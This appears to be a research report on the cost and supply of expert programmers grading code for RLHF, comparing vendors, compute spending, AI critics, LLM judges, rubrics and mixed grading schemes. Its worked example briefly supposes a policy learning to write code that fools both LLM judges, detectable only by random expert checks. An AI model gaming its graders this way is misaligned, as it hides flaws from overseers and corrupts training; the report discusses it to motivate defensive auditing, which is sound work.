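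Slow grading makes distribution shift worse. Suppose a team updates its policy about once a week, as Anthropic did in its 2022 project, but needs 21 weeks to grade 50,000 pairs. If it samples all the programs at the start, the last ones graded will come from a policy about 20 versions old. If it samples new programs every week, each version gets only about 2,400 graded pairs. Spending more per hour helps only if it brings in more raters or makes them faster.

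Adding raters can shorten a round. About 1,300 people working 30 hours a week could finish the 21-week round in just over three weeks. Some projects are this large. In an older article about Turing, a startup that supplies programmers to AI companies, The Information reported that Google managers asked whether improving their model's coding would take 500, 800 or 1,000 programmers. Sacra writes that individual Mercor projects can involve more than 5,000 contractors, though they are not necessarily programmers.

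Many raters also work fewer than 30 hours a week. A listing from the vendor AfterQuery asks engineers for 10 to 20 hours a week over two to three weeks, or 20 to 60 hours in total. A team relying on such people would need 325 to 975 of them for the 19,500-hour round. Most would leave before the next round, and replacements with less experience of the guidelines could apply a different standard.

Vendors try to shorten the delay by recruiting before they have work to offer. Mercor keeps its *Software Engineering Expert* listing open because projects start at short notice. According to AITraining.jobs' *Sr. Full-Stack Software Engineer at micro1*, half of coding roles disappear within 27.3 days of being listed. Vendors may be filling these roles quickly, but they also remove roles when customers cancel projects.

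Relying on one vendor also risks delay. Sacra reports that Meta paused all work with Mercor after hackers broke into the vendor's systems in 2026. A team in the middle of a round would have had to wait or switch vendors, and switching would have made its new grades harder to compare with its old ones.

For the largest companies, a delay in grading can cost more than the grading itself. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, or $365 million a week. If late grades left 1% of that capacity idle for a week, the loss would be about $3.7 million, more than the whole bill for the short round. This is an upper estimate for that 1%, since a well-run lab would find other uses for its chips, but a lab might still pay more for faster grading to avoid such losses.

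### Human data and computing

Published comparisons of spending on human data and computing reach opposite conclusions, mainly because they count different things. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compared the total estimated 2024 revenue of data vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor with the cost of computing for six leading models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They found that data cost 3.1 times as much.

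But they counted only the final training run of each model. Epoch AI estimates that final runs accounted for about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. If final runs were also a tenth of the total at the other companies, data spending would have been about 0.3 times computing spending instead of 3.1 times. Some of the vendors' revenue also came from customers other than the makers of those six models, and excluding it would lower the ratio further.

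Epoch AI cites reporting that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. By September 2025, according to reporting cited by Barber and Denain, the company had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. That would be about a quarter of what it spent on training in 2025, and a smaller share of its 2026 training spending if that rose. The $1 billion would have paid for simulated software and tasks rather than preference grades, and would have covered far more than code.

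Zhu and Kang's comparison makes more sense for small projects. Training SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, took about $360 of computing and 600 annotated examples. Zhu and Kang assume each example cost $100, which makes the data 167 times as expensive as the computing. Even at $10 per example, the data would cost about 17 times as much. A university group could therefore afford the computing to train a small code model but not the programmers to grade its output.

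Better data can also save computing. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that labs should pay more for good training tasks because each one uses so much computing. At Grok 4's price of $15 per million output tokens, an attempt of 100,000 tokens costs $1.50, and training makes many attempts at every task. The company forecast that computing would cost a few thousand dollars per task within a year. Mechanize sells such tasks, so it stands to gain from this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound and also applies to human grades. Buying cheap grades is a poor choice if the lab then spends a hundred times as much training a policy on the errors in them.

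Some people expect spending on data to catch up with spending on computing. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue predicts that it will exceed $100 billion a year by 2030 as companies run out of free text and pay experts to create difficult tasks. That would be over 30 times Mercor's annualized revenue in October 2026, which Sacra estimates at $3 billion. Much of the money would go to licensing private data and building tasks that models can attempt repeatedly, so the forecast doesn't imply a similar rise in spending on preference grades.

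### Whether money is the bottleneck

Money probably isn't the main limit for the largest AI companies. A $15.9 million round is less than 0.1% of OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on research computing. Ten rounds in which each rating takes four hours would cost $765 million, or about 4% of that spending, which is expensive but possible. For smaller teams, money is often the deciding factor. Lambert writes that many new teams skip human data and use AI feedback or existing reward models.

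The supply of programmers is harder to judge. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, says Mercor's network has more than five million experts. Sacra counts about 30,000 who are active in a given week, which is a better guide to how much work the company can deliver. In January 2026, Angelo reported, Mercor's website listed payments to its experts of about $2 million a day. At $86 an hour, that pays for roughly 23,000 hours of work a day. A round with 50-minute ratings would have taken all of Mercor's experts, including its doctors and lawyers, more than five days. With four-hour ratings, it would have taken them 26 days.

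Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to documents described in The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of the revenue came from companies that build foundation models, so a few customers compete for much of Mercor's capacity. But advertised pay for coding work is only 20% above the median for all AI training work, which doesn't suggest a severe shortage of ordinary programmers. Senior engineers who know a particular codebase could still be hard to find, and an average over all coding jobs wouldn't show that.

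People who run these projects complain more about management than recruitment. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard" but that managing them and checking their work is. A researcher said it was hard to keep contractors motivated and make sure they weren't just using language models. Both were talking about building training tasks, so this is only indirect evidence about preference grades. The problem should be at least as bad for grades, because developers can run and debug a faulty test, but a careless preference looks the same as a careful one.

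Paying more can buy some accuracy. A programmer who earns $120 an hour and gets 15% of grades wrong provides about as much information per dollar as one who earns $60 and gets 25% wrong, because each of the cheaper programmer's grades carries about half as much information. A specialist who gets only 10% wrong is a better buy than the $60 programmer, even at twice the price. This comparison assumes that graders make mistakes independently. If the cheaper graders all miss the same flaw, buying more of their grades won't reveal it.

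But a team can't compare raters this way unless it knows their error rates. In CodePrefBench, more time and higher confidence weren't associated with better verdicts, and advertised pay depends partly on where a programmer lives, so the team needs to test raters on programs with known answers. If 200 raters each graded 20 such programs at 50 minutes per program, the work would take 3,333 hours and cost about $283,000 in pay, less than 3% of what raters would earn for the 50-minute round. Preparing reliable answers for realistic changes would cost extra, and the team would have to replace the test programs as the policy's mistakes changed.

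## Trials of ways to use fewer expert hours

Language models can now do much of the reading involved in grading code, often for a few cents per review. For short programs with clear requirements, they can do most of the expert's work. For changes to large projects, the methods tried so far either accept many faulty programs or still need experts to write and check the grading criteria. The evidence on AI critiques is fairly direct, because OpenAI tested them with the programmers who graded ChatGPT's answers. Most evidence on the other methods comes from students, volunteers and benchmarks. None of these trials measured how a method's accuracy changed over successive rounds of training.

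### AI critiques for human raters

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family that writes comments on code. A rater can start by checking the faults CriticGPT lists instead of searching the whole program for them.

In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside the folder `/safedir`. Its code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also open a file in a folder called `/safedir2`. CriticGPT identified the flaw, though it also exaggerated some lesser problems.

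The training data for CriticGPT took months of raters' work. Contractors edited subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. OpenAI asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings, and trained CriticGPT to score well on that reward model.

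For comparison, contractors from the same pool wrote reviews without help. They reported a median of five years of Python experience, could run the code, and typically took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did, and raters preferred its critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to the humans' shorter reviews, then to their unfamiliarity with particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

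Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of comparisons on mistakes that ChatGPT made by itself. An earlier rater had already caught these mistakes, so they were easier for people to spot than the inserted bugs. The result doesn't measure how well CriticGPT finds natural mistakes that raters miss.

A preference for a critique is also weaker evidence than a count of bugs found. In *On Assessing the Relevance of Code Reviews Authored by Generative Models* (Heumüller and Ortmeier, 2025), four students and professional developers ranked reviews of 280 pieces of code from a question-and-answer site. The raters placed GPT-3.5's reviews above human ones, including those the code's author had accepted as the best answer. The researchers had told them to ignore style but couldn't rule out that polished wording had swayed them. This was less of a problem for OpenAI's raters, because they had a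 description of the known bug.

In a third condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them. Their reviews were more complete than those of people working alone, and other raters preferred them 60% of the time. These teams invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone, but more than people working alone. Contractors often kept or deleted the model's comments and seldom added their own, and the teams were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone. People contributed mainly by removing false alarms, and they sometimes failed to do so. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) announced that the company was starting to bring such critics into its RLHF grading. The limitations it lists include raters mislabeling answers after reading about invented bugs.

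McAleese and colleagues didn't report whether assisted reviews took less time, so the trial shows that assistance improved reviews but not whether it saved expert hours. They also didn't train a code model on the assisted grades, but assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy. They warned that a critic could add consistent biases of its own.

### Known bugs, "flawless" answers and hard problems

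Raters agreed much more on whether a critique had caught a known bug than on whether it was thorough or nitpicky. They often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary ChatGPT code was better, and agreed more when the form described a bug to look for. Critics trained on code without inserted bugs did far worse in automated tests, and McAleese and colleagues suspect the noisier rankings were the cause.

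Planting bugs can therefore produce more consistent grades from the same number of expert hours. But planted bugs differ from the ones a model writes, and one version of CriticGPT learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person who could see the critique reviewed the answer. In 24% of those cases, the reviewer judged that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check, a second rater who saw no critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

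The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general, so the two figures don't show that critiques made people four times as good at finding faults. If CriticGPT flagged a quarter of the answers, 24% of those would be 6% of the total, the same share that second raters found unaided. Even then, CriticGPT would have saved people from rereading the other three quarters.

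On hard competition problems, CriticGPT's help made no significant difference to contractors' accuracy. They had 20 minutes to choose between a solution that passed its tests and one that failed, with or without a critique of each, and couldn't run the code. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve such problems, and a single critique from a similar model usually couldn't find the errors in the wrong solutions. The trial used an early critic, but any critic no stronger than the policy may miss the policy's errors.

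### Critics and AI reviewers since 2024

Newer models are better than many experts at judging whether an argument about code is sound, which is close to what a rater does with an AI critique. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on solutions to Python problems, together with written arguments that each solution was right or wrong. The best model scored 0.97 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 0.89 for experts. When an argument was unsound, the model's explanation matched a reference explanation 77% of the time, and the experts' did 60% of the time.

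Models and experts both did badly on arguments that reached the correct verdict for the wrong reason. The best model explained the flaw in 40% of these and the experts in 26%, though the experts also disagreed with one another about what the flaws were. A rater who checks a critique of this kind will probably approve it. That does little harm if the team keeps only the verdict, but it matters if the team also trains a model on the explanation.

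Reviewing changes to a real project is much harder. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that AI agents had made to Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed a stricter set of tests. The models could run code and write their own tests.

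Every model at every effort setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes. Opus 5.5 accepted 67% at low effort and 45% at high effort, and Haiku 5.5 accepted 78% and 51%. The models rejected correct changes in only 27 of 315 reviews. The current models in Farrag's study accepted only about 1% of buggy short functions. Part of the difference arises because every wrong change in the Django study had already passed one set of tests.

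The labels are also open to dispute. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the request may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked, so a reviewer could reasonably have accepted them. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that requires an AI review before code is merged, but this result does not favour the tool.

A reviewer that makes mistakes can still be worth its price. Opus 5.5 cost about 9 cents per review on average, and Haiku 5.5 about half a cent. Among agents' Django changes that pass the ordinary tests, 16.7% fail the stricter ones. A reviewer that accepted 45% of these wrong changes and 91% of the correct ones would lower the wrong share to about 9% among the changes it accepted.

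### Tests and static checks as the reward

Automatic tests save the most expert labour, though experts still have to write them. The tests also leave some behaviour unchecked, and their signal is coarse because a program that fails one case and a program that won't start can both score zero.

Ouyang and colleagues (2026) compared rewards that require running the code with rewards that don't. They trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on hard problems, using one kind of reward at a time. For Qwen2.5-Coder, running the tests worked best, raising its HumanEval score from 88.4% to 91.5%. Static checking, in which a tool looks for errors without running the program, lowered the original score to 85.4%. But for some of the other models, static checking did better than running tests on most benchmarks, and it cut training time by up to half.

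Static checking often made little difference. It raised Seed-Coder's HumanEval score from 84.8% to 85.4%, which is one extra problem out of 164. Rewarding DiffuCoder only for valid syntax was a poor choice of check and cut its score from 65.2% to 49.4%. Static checks need no expert time per program and no test suite, but they don't show whether a valid program does what the user asked.

### How well LLM judges agree with people

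Tests can't replace human opinions about readability or usefulness, but an LLM judge might. To find out, researchers need to compare how well it agrees with people to how well people agree with one another. *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for ten tasks from earlier studies. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for six of them, averaged over pairs of raters. The models are GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

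| Task | Two people | A person and a model | Two models | Human ratings saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this summary of the code accurate? | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 33% |
| Are these two summaries similar? | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 16.5% |
| Does this variable's name fit its value? | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 9% |
| Do these two functions have the same goal? | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 33% |
| Does this requirement state a cause and effect? | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 30% |
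| Did this change fix the tool's warning? | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 25% |

The last column shows how many ratings GPT-4 could supply before overall agreement changed by a statistically significant amount. Ahmed and colleagues replaced at most one person's rating per item, so the saving could not exceed a third when three people rated each item. Replacing more would have made agreement look higher than it was, because the models often agree with each other.

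The savings depend on a lenient standard. On the task about warnings, people agreed closely with each other and hardly at all with the models, yet GPT-4 could supply up to a quarter of the ratings without a statistically significant change. The variable-name task had only 40 items, so even a fairly large change could have gone undetected.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest first checking whether several models agree with each other, which costs almost nothing. On tasks where the models agreed, they usually agreed with people too (a rank correlation of 0.65 across the ten tasks). The exception was judging whether a summary was concise, where agreement (alpha) was 0.74 between models but only 0.21 between models and people. People also barely agreed with each other on this task.

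More capable models haven't clearly improved on these results for subjective questions. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) looked at judgements of code summaries, readability and commit messages (the notes programmers attach to changes). Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better than the older judges from the original studies, and those older judges all did worse overall than a typical human rater.

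He and colleagues also corrected a bias in how researchers make this comparison. Many studies compare the judge with the median of several people's ratings, but compare people with each other one at a time. The median is steadier than any one person's rating, so this makes the judge's agreement with people look better by comparison. It is fairer to hold out one person and compare that person's ratings with the median of the others.

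Comparing a model with a panel of human raters on items the panel disagreed about can also mislead, because choosing those items makes the panel look bad next to anyone outside it. On such a set of code summaries, GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat people at judging content, but a held-out person put in its place also seemed to beat the panel.

LLM judges do much better when the question is narrow and factual. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two doctoral students in security decided whether 50 reported flaws matched known vulnerabilities. They agreed on all 50, and an LLM judge agreed with them on 48. As with OpenAI's planted bugs, the graders had a reference to compare each report against, which is easier than having to find the flaw.

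In its review of earlier work, *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes LLM judges of code as sensitive to model choice, task format and prompt wording. Updating a judge between rounds therefore carries the same risk as changing vendors.

### Rubrics that experts write once

Instead of grading each program, an expert can write a rubric for each task, which an LLM judge then applies. If a rubric takes two hours to write and try out, it saves expert time from the third attempt onward when grading an attempt by hand takes 50 minutes, or from the sixteenth when grading takes 7.8 minutes. Training can involve hundreds of attempts at each task, so the potential saving is large.

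There is little direct evidence that this works for code. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which a rubric-based judge of code changes could be reliable with a person involved. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the instructions that human raters had used, and found agreement unsatisfactory until they added a few graded examples. An expert who writes a rubric should probably also grade three or four sample programs.

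Small mistakes in applying a rubric add up. If a judge is right about each of ten criteria 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get all ten right for only 60% of programs. Weights also matter, because if correctness is one of ten equal criteria, a wrong program that satisfies the other nine scores 90%. Masud and colleagues advise counting style only once a program passes its tests, which avoids this problem.

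Experts may also need to write the rubric more than once. In Shankar and colleagues' study, most practitioners wanted to revise their criteria within an hour, after they saw new kinds of bad output. A policy that changes every round will keep producing new kinds. Using the first round's rubric in the fourth keeps the standard the same, which prevents one form of drift, but by then the model may be making mistakes that the experts didn't foresee when they wrote the rubric.

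### Pooling the grades of less expert raters

Wong and Tan, whose faulty program for the highest common factor appeared in the first section, tried to replace a few experts with a weighted crowd. Their method, cRLHF, asks several people to mark each line of a program as correct or wrong. It estimates each person's reliability, p, from questions with known answers, and combines the votes on a line like this:

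log odds that the line is correct = sum of vote × ln(p / (1 − p))

A vote is 1 for correct and −1 for wrong. Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time marks a line wrong, and two raters who are right 60% of the time mark it correct. The weighted sum is 0.41 + 0.41 − 2.20, or about −1.39, which gives the line a 20% chance of being correct. A simple majority vote would have marked it correct.

As coursework, ten students, from beginners to experts, marked programs for 15 problems per model. The researchers used 19 hidden test questions to measure their reliability. Each program's reward was the share of its lines that the students' combined vote accepted, so the researchers didn't need a reward model.

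On average, the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose by only 0.2 percentage points on both HumanEval and MBPP, and only eight of the 17 models improved on HumanEval. For any one model, a change of that size could easily be chance. Wong and Tan attribute the small gains to the small amount of feedback. They didn't compare the weighted votes with a plain majority or with experts' grades, so the experiment can't show whether the weighting helped.

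Even with perfect raters, the reward can be high for a program that doesn't work. Two of the six lines in the faulty program need changing, so perfect raters would give it a score of 0.67, although it returns the wrong answer for most inputs. In a 100-line program, a fatal mistake on one line would lower the score by only 0.01. The formula also assumes that raters err independently, but students on the same course may well overlook the same bugs.

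### Signals from people using coding tools

Users of coding tools constantly give opinions about code for free. BigCodeArena, a public site where people run two models' programs and vote, collected 14,123 conversations in five months. Zhuo and colleagues offered free access to the models instead of pay, and recruited 15 volunteer experts. They dropped conversations that had only one exchange or in which nobody ran the code, which left 4,731 votes. At that rate, collecting 50,000 votes would take more than four years, though a company with millions of users could do it much faster.

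People voting this way mostly reward what they can see. Much of the site's traffic concerns web pages, games and diagrams, where running the program reveals a lot. A visitor is unlikely to notice a security flaw or code that will be hard to maintain. The site shows both answers only when both are finished, so that people don't simply vote for the faster model.

LLM judges were poor at predicting these votes. The best model in the 2025 test matched users 66% of the time when it saw the results of running the code. Users could choose either program or a tie. Seeing the results raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with users from 57% to 62%, but lowered one open model's from 57% to 47%. Zhuo and colleagues don't report how often two users would cast the same vote, so some of the mismatch between judges and users may be due to disagreement among users.

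Companies can also track whether programmers adopt a suggestion. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. The adopted AI suggestions were associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than the adopted human ones. But a programmer may ignore a valid suggestion because it's trivial or arrives at a bad time, and may adopt a faulty one that looks fine. Qwen's records of engineers' replies to its assistant have the same weakness. They save nearly all the cost of grading, but they only measure whether a busy engineer was satisfied.

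### Deciding which programs need an expert

A team can have models grade most programs and experts grade the rest, provided it can tell which programs the models are likely to misgrade.

A model's low confidence in its answer is one sign that an item still needs a human rating. When Ahmed and colleagues replaced human ratings on the items where GPT-4 assigned its answer the highest probability, agreement held up better than when they chose items at random. On most datasets, though, GPT-4 disagreed with the majority of human raters on some items even among the tenth where it was most confident. CriticGPT's reward model gave a similar signal, since answers whose critiques it scored highly were more likely to contain a real problem.

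Disagreement between two judges is another sign, and a team can measure it without access to a model's probabilities. Some of these disagreements will be matters of taste, which one expert's opinion can't settle. A programmer should be able to mark such a pair as "no right answer" so that the team doesn't train on it as a firm preference.

The harm that mistakes can do in code that handles passwords or payments is a reason to use experts even when the judges agree. The developers in CodePrefBench called most of the security pairs ties, so grading this kind of code needs security specialists, not just more programmers.

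None of these rules catches mistakes that the judges share and make with high confidence. To find those, a team has to send experts a random sample of the cases where the judges agree.

### A worked example

Take the earlier round of 50,000 pairs, in which each rating takes 50 minutes and costs the company about $106. Suppose that two LLM judges are both right on 72% of pairs, both wrong on 8%, and disagree on the other 20%, and that each is wrong on 18% of pairs overall. Suppose also that a programmer is wrong on 12.5% of the pairs on which the judges agree and on 25% of the harder pairs on which they disagree. These error rates are invented for illustration.

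In the mixed scheme, one programmer grades each of the 10,000 disputed pairs. Programmers also grade 2,000 of the agreed pairs, chosen at random, to check the judges. These 12,000 ratings cost about $1.28 million. Having both judges read both programs in every pair adds about $17,000, at 9 cents a review.

| Who grades | Expert ratings | Cost | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three programmers on every pair, majority vote | 150,000 | $15.9 million | 6.6% |
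| One programmer on every pair | 50,000 | $5.3 million | 15% |
| One LLM judge on every pair | 0 | $9,000 | 18% |
| Two judges, with one programmer on disputed pairs | 12,000 | $1.3 million | 13% |
| Two judges, with three programmers on disputed pairs | 32,000 | $3.4 million | 11.1% |

The mixed scheme makes fewer errors than one programmer per pair and costs a quarter as much. It gets 13% of labels wrong, with 8 points coming from mistakes that both judges made and 5 from the programmers' mistakes. Using three programmers on disputed pairs reduces only the programmers' mistakes, so it cannot bring the total below 8%. Having three specialists also grade 1,000 high-stakes pairs would add about $0.3 million.

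In the random check, programmers would disagree with the judges on about 400 of the 2,000 pairs. The judges would be wrong in only 175 of those cases and the programmer in the other 225, so a team that accepted every objection would overestimate the judges' error rate by a factor of two.

Suppose the policy learns to write code that fools both judges, so that their shared mistakes double from 8% to 16% of pairs while they still disagree on 20%. The share of wrong labels would rise from 13% to 21%, but the number of disputed pairs and the bill would stay the same. Only the random check would reveal the problem, with objections rising from about 400 to 550. Dropping that check would save about $0.2 million, but the team wouldn't know that its grades were getting worse.

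### Whether the bottleneck has gone or moved

Tests and models have arguably removed the need for most expert grading. Current models miss very few bugs in short functions, and the best beat experts at checking arguments about code. Using them costs cents, compared with a hundred dollars for a programmer. In the worked example, expert time falls from 125,000 hours to 10,000. A team that trains mainly on self-contained problems with sound tests may need hardly any preference grades from programmers.

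The opposing view is that experts now have to do different work. Shen and colleagues argue that review is becoming the bottleneck in software development. They cite usage data from more than 10,000 developers, in which the time spent on each review rose 91% in teams that relied heavily on AI. Their own experiment shows how much checking an automatic grader needs. They started from tests that other researchers had already strengthened and inspected by hand. When they rechecked the labels these tests produced for 90 code changes, they overturned 11, mostly because a test required a detail that was not in the request.

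The second view fits the evidence better for long changes to real projects, where AI reviewers still accept many wrong changes and the labels need expert judgement. The remaining work may still be affordable. Paying senior engineers $200 an hour for the 10,000 hours in the worked example would cost $2 million. With the vendor's share added, the company's bill would be about $3 million, less than a fifth of the $15.9 million for three ordinary programmers on every pair. However much it pays, though, the company may not find enough programmers who can catch a mistake that two strong models have both missed, and no public trial appears to have measured how many can.
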